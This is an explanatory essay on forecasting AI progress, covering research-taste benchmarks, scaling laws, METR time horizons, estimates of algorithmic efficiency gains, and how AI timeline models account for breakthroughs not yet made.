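Researchers usually have to propose experiments as well as judge them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight AI research problems. They keep these problems secret, but a similar one that they didn't use is to choose 500 million tokens (words or word fragments) from a pool of raw web text in nine languages so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

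The person or model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so programming skill matters less. The cycle repeats until it has used up 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI processor, or until 120 hours have passed. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The measure is

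compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed / processor hours the model needed

for the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first among 20 models with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between problems. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing power they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a given result.

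The models had a fast and reliable score to guide them, which people looking for a breakthrough often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems.

They also checked whether the models had come up with anything new. Another model searched the literature and put 540 of the final solutions into one of four classes:

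- *tuned*, an existing recipe with adjusted settings;
- *composed*, a new combination of existing parts;
- *modified*, with a substantial change to at least one part;
- *invented*, with at least one part that did not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was classed as invented, nor were any of about 1,600 others from the most successful attempts. Of the experts' solutions, 72% were composed, 20% tuned, 8% modified and none invented. This is weak evidence about people's ability to invent, since 24 experts who each had a 10% chance of inventing something would all fail about 8% of the time. A breakthrough also doesn't have to be "invented" in this sense. The transformer might have counted as composed or modified.

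An experimenter who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing power to obtain it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. Predicting that each score will equal the previous one gives an average error of 0.608, and random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have an average error about halfway between these two figures. This skill, too, applies only to experiments that somebody has already described.

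### Predicting which concepts will meet

New ideas often connect old ones, so a program might predict some of them by looking for missing connections. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 AI papers from 1992 to 2020 and linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. Programs then used the network as it stood one, three or five years before the end of the data to rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to become linked.

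Given one pair that later became linked and one that did not, the best programs ranked the linked pair higher up to 93% of the time. For pairs that at least three papers later mentioned, the figure was over 99%. These figures overstate how well the programs can pick out particular pairs, because only about 1–3% of pairs became linked. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million pairs become linked, and the scores for linked and unlinked pairs follow bell curves of equal width. At the 93% figure, a cut-off that catches half of the linked pairs also lets through more than 180,000 unlinked ones, so only about one selected pair in five would become linked.

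The method can't produce a concept that is missing from its data, because every prediction is one of the roughly 2.1 billion possible pairs of its 64,719 concepts. A new concept would add 64,719 more pairs, none of which the program could rank. Krenn and colleagues did include cases where a concept had no links at the starting date, but those concepts were already on the program's list. They had compiled the list from papers up to 2020, so it could include concepts that a forecaster at the starting date had never heard of.

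A breakthrough can also leave the network unchanged. Papers had linked attention with translation before the transformer appeared in 2017, so a program looking for new links would not have flagged that pair. The transformer's designers removed recurrence, and a list of concepts that appear together doesn't record what researchers leave out. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *Artificial intelligence predicts the future of artificial intelligence research*, which describes the version of the study published in 2023, calls predicting what researchers will work on "just a first step".

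### Trying to anticipate next year's papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether anyone can foresee ideas that nobody has stated. They gave six language models a collection of papers published up to the end of 2025 and asked them to propose new research in four areas of AI. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers from January to August 2026. Another model judged whether a proposal matched a paper in its problem, approach and other features.

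The 2026 papers also provided a human standard, because different groups sometimes publish similar ideas at about the same time. On average, the models' proposals reached 18% of that standard. The table shows the share of 2026 papers on machine learning systems that had a match. The ranges cover four ways of instructing the models.

| Compared with | Same problem | Same approach |
|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 4.0% |
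| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 7.1–12.1% | 0.8–1.3% |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.0–1.8% | 0.1–0.2% |

Problems were much easier to anticipate than approaches, as one would expect if describing how an idea is constructed requires knowing more of the idea. Even researchers who published in the same eight months rarely had the same approach. A forecaster who tried to name approaches a year earlier would probably have done worse.

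The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it compares each set of 300 proposals with more than 5,000 papers in this area. But when Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, the match rates levelled off well below the human standard. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. The training data of four of the six models may also have included some of the 2026 papers, but the two models whose data could not have included them matched more of the ideas.

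A proposal without a match could be a breakthrough that everyone else had missed. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Their average rating for expected success, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 47 for unmatched proposals and 72 for unmatched papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities. That may be right, but the ratings are opinions about whether ideas would work, and the experts in Wen and colleagues' study judged that no better than chance.

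## Forecasts from scaling, and the new ideas inside the trends

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend doesn't have to judge individual research ideas, because the trend includes the effects of those that succeed. AI researchers extrapolate how language models' error falls as computing power grows, and how the best models' abilities improve over time. These forecasts have usually been wrong by months or a few years, while many forecasts of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were wrong by decades. But the trends reflect new ideas as well as more computing power, so the forecasts' record doesn't show that a forecaster can follow computing power alone.

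### A worked extrapolation

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its error, which researchers call loss, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, the measure of surprise that Luo and colleagues used for BrainBench. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this scaling law to their results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

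L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or 1.2 × 10^20 in this case. If the developer makes both the model and the training text 70 times as large, training takes 4,900 times as many operations and the formula gives

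L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

On average, the smaller model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice between 13 equally likely options (e^2.58), and the larger model's is as uncertain as a choice between 7. The developer can calculate this before buying the computers, but only for models built and trained in the same way as the ones used to fit the formula.

### The correction of 2022 and the forecast for GPT-4

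Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had published scaling laws in 2020. They found that loss fell smoothly as computing power increased by many factors of ten. They also recommended putting most of a growing computing budget into larger models. With ten times the computing power, a developer following their advice would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2.

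The two recipes led to quite different models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their recipe, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It used a similar amount of computing power and performed better than Gopher. By Hoffmann's formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the computing power.

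Gundlach and colleagues list the causes that later researchers found for Kaplan's mistake. Kaplan's models were small, the parameter counts left out the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers, and every training run had a warm-up of the same length. The mistake was hard to notice at the sizes Kaplan tested. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, following Kaplan's advice wastes almost no computing power at 10^19 operations, but it takes 3.7 times as much as necessary at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 times as much at 10^23. Kaplan was right that loss would keep falling, but developers could have made it fall faster with a better idea about how to spend the same money.

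OpenAI made the best-known advance prediction with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the law to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, so this success doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

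### Why ability is harder to foresee than error

The same report shows that forecasts of abilities were less reliable. OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's success on groups of programming problems were mostly right, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a test of judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had become worse as they grew. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

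Loss averages over a huge number of small predictions, whereas many useful tasks require a long series of steps to go right. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

P(all k steps succeed) = p^k

For a ten-step task, raising p, the chance of success at each step, from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the chance of completing the task from 11% to 35%, and raising p to 0.95 increases it to 60%. A smooth improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. A forecaster who knew the loss exactly would still have to know how it translates into p and how many steps the task has.

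In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how AI models would score on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions on which the best model had scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, but that month Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%. The forecasters were closer on a broad test of knowledge, where they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

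Minerva started as PaLM, a very large language model that scored 8.8% on MATH. Google trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, which raised the score to 33.6%. Letting it attempt each problem many times and choosing its most common answer raised the score to 50.3%. Most of the improvement that the forecasters missed came from better data and a new way of using the model. The voting method was published in March 2022, seven months after the forecasts.

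### How METR measures ability

Benchmarks like MATH have a maximum score, so they stop being useful once models do well on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without a fixed maximum. Its researchers give models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long a skilled person needs for each. They then fit a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

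Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

For example, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes at its release. These figures imply β is about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 a 23% chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours. The horizon refers to the person's time, so GPT-5 might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

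In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found almost exactly the same long-run rate after a revision that added longer tasks. But in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

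A forecaster who started from one hour in March 2025 and trusted the older trend would have expected this for November 2026, 20 months later:

1 hour × 2^(20/7) = 7.2 hours

The reported horizon was almost four times as long as the older trend predicted. On that trend, models would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, about 13 months later than they did. The gap widens quickly because a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 10.

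Switching early to a faster trend would not have guaranteed a better forecast. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and it has a horizon of 5.3 hours under METR's revised method. METR also published doubling times for more recent periods, and a forecaster could have extrapolated from any of them.

| Trend used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
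| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 90 hours |

The reported 27 hours lies between the first two forecasts. The comparison is approximate because METR had changed the tasks. However, the choice of starting year changed the forecast by a factor of nearly five.

### What changed the trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of AI ability, apparently starting with the first reasoning models in 2024. The new idea behind these models probably caused much of the acceleration. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

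Anson Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that the change to reasoning models was worth up to a tenfold increase in training compute. The training budgets of notable models had been growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would normally have taken more than a year and a half. A forecaster who had only the time horizons from 2019 to 2023 could not have predicted the change.

Whether the faster pace lasts depends partly on how long this idea keeps producing gains. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than everything else. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not clearly begun by then.

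### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Several forecasts of these measures can now be checked, at least provisionally. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited an argument that much more reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025. The best model at that time had a horizon of just over two hours. He concluded that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but not dramatically faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than the argument had suggested.

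The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated how fast scores would rise on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems. A comment on tdo's post points out that the scenario's trend required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out in April and 75% in August, so the models gained 11 points instead of 21.

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that the old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

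By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice that of the best model two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test's tasks were still difficult for the model. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if METR could measure them.

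The first forecast looks better than the revision so far. If the time horizon grew at November's rate for another month and a half, it would rise from 27 hours to about 35, well inside Cotra's original range. However, she made the revised forecast for tasks like those in the earlier collection, and models may have longer horizons on those than on METR's new, harder tasks. Her revision also shows how much one noisy measurement can change a careful forecaster's estimate.

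### How much the horizons measure

Time horizons treat every tenfold increase in the time a task takes people as the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

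This may have made progress look faster in 2023 and 2024, when the best models crossed that range. It can't explain the growth since March 2025. The best horizons were already about an hour by then, and Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

Human completion times are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 collection and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months of progress. If the trend continues, the date when models reach a given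 horizon is therefore less uncertain than the horizon itself.

A harder problem is whether success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam uses an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

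Part of this gap could come from tasks that nobody could have completed as requested. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's test tasks have been through quality checks, so fewer of them are impossible. But to forecast when AI will do a company's research, a forecaster also has to predict performance on messy requests, and can't do that only from a trend measured on well-defined tasks.

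### How Ho and colleagues reached 22,000

All these trends combine computing power with better methods. To separate the two, researchers estimate the algorithmic efficiency gain, the factor by which better methods cut the computing power needed for a fixed result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the most widely used estimate in four steps.

1. They collected published results for language models on three standard collections of text. About 231 models had all the necessary details.
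2. They took Hoffmann's scaling law and replaced the model's size N and data D with "effective" values, which grow with the publication date Y: N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)), where Y₀ is a reference date.
3. They chose the growth rates a and b, along with the law's other constants, to fit the results. If a newer model does better than an older one of the same size with the same amount of data, the formula attributes the difference to better methods.
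4. They combined the two rates. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective computing power would double every 8, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

Ho and colleagues' preferred version implies that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. They extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a roughly 22,000-fold gain. That is 14.4 doublings, which take nine and a half years at eight months each.

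The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the same nine and a half years, the slow end would give a gain of about 270-fold and the fast end about 50 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive, and they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two models in their data. In a later paper, Parker Whitfill argues that the estimate may be about ten times too high, because newer models also tend to have more computing power.

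The 22,000-fold gain gives a rough idea of how much of the scaling record came from new ideas. Ho and colleagues estimate that computing power grew about a millionfold over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains make a 22-billion-fold increase, of which better algorithms account for about 42% on a logarithmic scale. A second estimate, based on the predicted errors of particular models, attributes between 5% and 40% to algorithms. By either method, computing power seems to have contributed more than new ideas, but the contribution of ideas was too large to ignore.

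This method can't show whether the ideas arrived steadily, because its formula assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate. It would fit a smooth curve even if the gains came in a few large jumps. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't reliably measure individual innovations or changes over short periods.

### Removing the ideas one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the individual ideas that contributed to the total. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one part at a time, and measured how each change affected the computing power needed to reach the same loss.

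| Newer choice | Compared with | Saving in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each operation | Rescaling afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | A simpler rule, SGD | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sine and cosine waves | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | An older function, GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | One another | Less than 1.05 times |

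None of these ideas doubled efficiency on its own, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, suggests that a small modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as a recurrent network. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. They suggest that removing one part from a modern design does extra damage because the other parts no longer fit.

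Published estimates for improvements they had not tested bring the small-scale total to roughly 76-fold. These improvements are mixtures of experts (about 2-fold), better training data (up to 3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold). Ho's figure of 22,000 is still about 290 times larger.

The benefits of the newer transformer parts stayed nearly constant at larger sizes, unlike the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks, which grows with scale. With C as the number of training operations, the fits for an early-style transformer and a recurrent network were

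transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 / C^0.089

recurrent network: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

The transformer has a larger exponent, so its error falls faster as C rises. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, its loss would be about 0.8 above the minimum. A recurrent network would need roughly 1,300 times as many operations to reach the same loss.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the transformer, assuming developers followed Kaplan's advice, and the rest to Hoffmann's correction of that advice. With the other improvements they could count, the total is about 3,360.

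| Improvement | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. For example, log(352) / log(3,360) is 72%.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate of 22,000, but the difference may not mean much. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss measured at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes Ho's estimate. The division among ideas seems more reliable than the total, since the same two changes accounted for most of the progress in every version. That division could still change if better data matters more, because the experiments did not vary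 the training data.

### When did the transformer make its contribution?

The transformer has one publication date, but estimates of its efficiency gain depend on the scale and on what it replaces. Ho and colleagues' formula gives a 7.2-fold gain, and they mention an experiment by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown in which the transformer cut the computing power needed for English–French translation 61-fold compared with a 2014 network. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets, although the two figures use slightly different transformers.

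At one doubling every eight months, a gain of 7.2 equals almost two years of progress, a gain of 77 about four years, and a gain of 352 more than five and a half. A historian who credits the transformer's whole gain of 352 to 2017 will find a huge jump followed by several slow years, while one who credits each year with the extra benefit the transformer brought at that year's budgets will find fairly steady progress.

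The choice of baseline can create a trend in measured efficiency. According to Gundlach and colleagues, if training budgets keep growing 4.1-fold a year, the efficiency advantage of modern transformers over recurrent networks grows by about 63% a year, even with no new ideas. Compared with earlier transformers, the same series of models has a constant advantage of about twofold, which comes from using a mixture of experts. A forecast that "algorithmic efficiency will rise by 60% a year" could therefore come true even if developers only bought more computers.

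Forecasters also have trouble recognizing such an idea when it appears. Ho and colleagues point out that some older designs are more efficient than transformers at very small scales. A researcher with a small budget might therefore reject a method that would be a breakthrough at a larger scale. A forecaster who sees a modest result in a new paper should allow some probability that the gain will grow with scale, and should look for results at several sizes, because a difference in scaling exponents matters more than the gain at any one size.

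### Do many unforeseen ideas make a smooth trend?

Forecasters can predict the combined effect of many ideas without foreseeing each one, if there are enough ideas and each has a small effect. Suppose a field produces about 100 useful ideas per decade, each improving efficiency by about 10.5%. Together they multiply efficiency by roughly 22,000. If the ideas arrive independently, the number in a decade will usually be between 90 and 110, so efficiency will usually grow by a factor of between about 8,000 and 60,000.

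Now suppose the same gain comes from about four ideas per decade, each worth a factor of 12. A decade with only two such ideas, or with six, would be quite normal, and the gain would then be about 150-fold or 3-million-fold. Any three-year period would also have a 30% chance of producing none. The average trend is the same in both cases, but only the field with many small ideas has a trend that a forecaster can rely on for a few years.

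Evidence from other fields gives the idea of a smooth trend some support. Ho and colleagues describe estimates that better algorithms have done as much as doubling computing power every one to two years in several areas of computer science. In image recognition, the computing power needed to match a leading 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years. But researchers are more likely to measure progress where there has been some. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson examined more than 100 families of algorithms and found that many had stagnated while others had improved enormously. Depending on how they measured it, between 30% and 43% had improved faster than hardware on moderately large problems. A forecaster who assumed steady improvement in a randomly chosen family would often have expected too much.

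Language models look more like the case with a few large ideas, since two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Ho and colleagues had considered whether the transformer was a one-off advance followed by less important ones, but found this less convincing because the estimated rate of progress did not fall after 2018 and may have risen slightly. Gundlach's results suggest how both findings could be true. If the transformer's advantage grew with computing power, and computing power grew steadily, efficiency would have kept rising smoothly for years after the transformer was introduced.

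So the trend may have been forecastable because of developers' budgets rather than the number of ideas. Budgets grew at a fairly regular rate, and a forecaster could predict that growth from investment plans and chip orders. If budgets stop growing, the gains in efficiency might slow too, even though the two look like separate trends. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks progress could then be much slower if many algorithms only help at larger scales. He also mentions, as evidence on the other side, that METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks in AI research. The possible link between budgets and efficiency matters a great deal for models of when advanced AI will arrive, because many of them extrapolate efficiency and computing power separately.

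The time horizons don't settle the argument either. They doubled about every seven months for six years, a period that included many ideas nobody had predicted, as one would expect if progress came from many small contributions. Then a single family of methods, reinforcement learning for reasoning, seems to have roughly doubled the speed. A forecaster in March 2025 could have extrapolated the seven-month trend and still assigned some probability to a change in its rate. For instance, a forecaster who gave a 30% chance to a 3.6-month doubling time and 70% to the old one would have predicted a 30% chance of a horizon of about 47 hours by November 2026 and a 70% chance of about 7 hours. The actual figure of 27 hours was between the two, so even this forecaster would have needed a wider range of rates.

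## How AI timeline models treat breakthroughs not yet made

Anyone who estimates when advanced AI will arrive has to allow for breakthroughs that nobody has made yet. Some timeline models include this allowance in a growth rate, and others include it as a separate probability. Two models can therefore produce the same date from very different assumptions about future breakthroughs.

### Missing ideas as extra computing power

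Early forecasters mostly considered hardware, according to a history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the processing speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Forecasts like these assume somebody will have found the right methods by the time the hardware is fast enough.

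Ajeya Cotra allowed for better methods in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, and when developers would have that much. The report's median date was 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra converted improvements in methods into the increase in computing power that would have had the same effect. The combined quantity is called effective compute:

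effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer runs ten times as many operations and switches to a method that needs a third as many for the same result, effective compute rises 30-fold.

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year and methods don't improve, developers reach that level in 4.9 years. If better methods also halve the required computing power every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows 11-fold a year and the wait falls to 2.9 years. Future breakthroughs bring the date forward by two years in this example, although the forecaster hasn't described any of them.

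This approach suits breakthroughs that reduce the computing power needed for an existing ability. It is less suitable if present methods could not produce AGI with any affordable amount of computing power, because developers would then need a particular new idea rather than a general gain in efficiency. The comparison with the brain shows that some physical system can think like a person using a brain's resources, but not when people will find a way to build one.

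Any error in the efficiency trend also shifts the forecast date. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which added the automation of AI research to an approach like Cotra's, originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and by December 2025 the same model with updated inputs produced medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Missing ideas as the output of research

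The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doesn't use the brain as its reference point. Its model extrapolates what AI systems can already do and has three stages:

1. Time horizons keep growing until AI can do all of a company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder.
2. AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher.
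3. AI does all the research needed to improve itself.

In the model, the speed of research depends on the amount of coding labour, the computing power available for experiments, and research taste. Research makes software more efficient, but each further gain takes more effort because ideas get harder to find. The model includes breakthroughs not yet made in these efficiency gains and has no separate step at which progress stops until one of them is made.

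Once AI does all the research, progress can speed up or slow down depending on how much harder new ideas become to find. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the previous one, the larger workforce finishes it in 1.5/2 = 75% of the time, so progress accelerates. If each doubling takes three times as much research, it takes 50% longer than the last, so progress slows. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* represents this effect with a parameter called r, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. The value of r also depends on how much researchers working in parallel slow one another down.

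The AI Futures Project is unsure whether successive doublings of research speed will get faster or slower. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

Assumptions about ideas also explain part of a large change in the group's forecasts. In its earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, the group implicitly assumed that gains in software efficiency would not get harder to find. It later corrected this and lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. These two changes pushed back the median date for a "superhuman coder" by about two years. All the changes together pushed it back by roughly three to five years, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence.

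The shape of the trend matters just as much. In 40–45% of the earlier model's runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, an endless series of doublings takes

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10d months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. The newer model also usually assumes that doublings get easier, on the grounds that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. Assuming steady doublings instead moved the Automated Coder forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, five years later, to 2034.

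Kokotajlo considers two abilities that present systems might lack: learning continually on the job and learning from as little data as people do. He isn't sure that AI needs either of them to speed up AI research dramatically, and he expects such breakthroughs to come soon after that speedup. But if AI can't automate research without one of these abilities, the model's dates are too early. Kokotajlo also considered giving new paradigms a yearly percentage chance of changing the trend, which would amount to a hazard rate for breakthroughs.

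Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to date the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, then

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

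Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028. With a present uplift of 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is 44 months and ends in spring 2030.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. Another reason for caution is that all three methods extrapolate recent growth. If growth will stop until somebody has a particular idea, all three are wrong in the same direction, and forecasters can't detect the error by comparing them.

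### Missing ideas as one factor in a product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, assigned a separate probability to the invention of the missing algorithms. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. To estimate its probability, they multiplied the probabilities of ten steps they considered necessary. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

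| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Somebody invents a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Somebody invents cheap, good robots and produces them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions don't derail progress (five steps) | 38% together |
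| All ten steps | 0.4% |

To choose the 60%, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at four problems that AI had not solved despite years of work: walking, driving, radiology and simulating a tiny worm. They concluded that something fundamental was missing, though they couldn't say what it was or whether it was one thing. But researchers had invented the transformer and another important type of network within the first decade of training on graphics processors, and 20 years remained. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found it hard to justify 80% or more.

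If the algorithms depend on a single idea, a 60% chance over 20 years corresponds to a hazard rate of −ln(0.4)/20, or about 0.046 a year. If they depend on two ideas, found one after the other, a rate of 0.10 a year for each gives a 59% chance. Readers therefore can't tell from the 60% how many ideas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought were missing, or how quickly they expected researchers to find each one.

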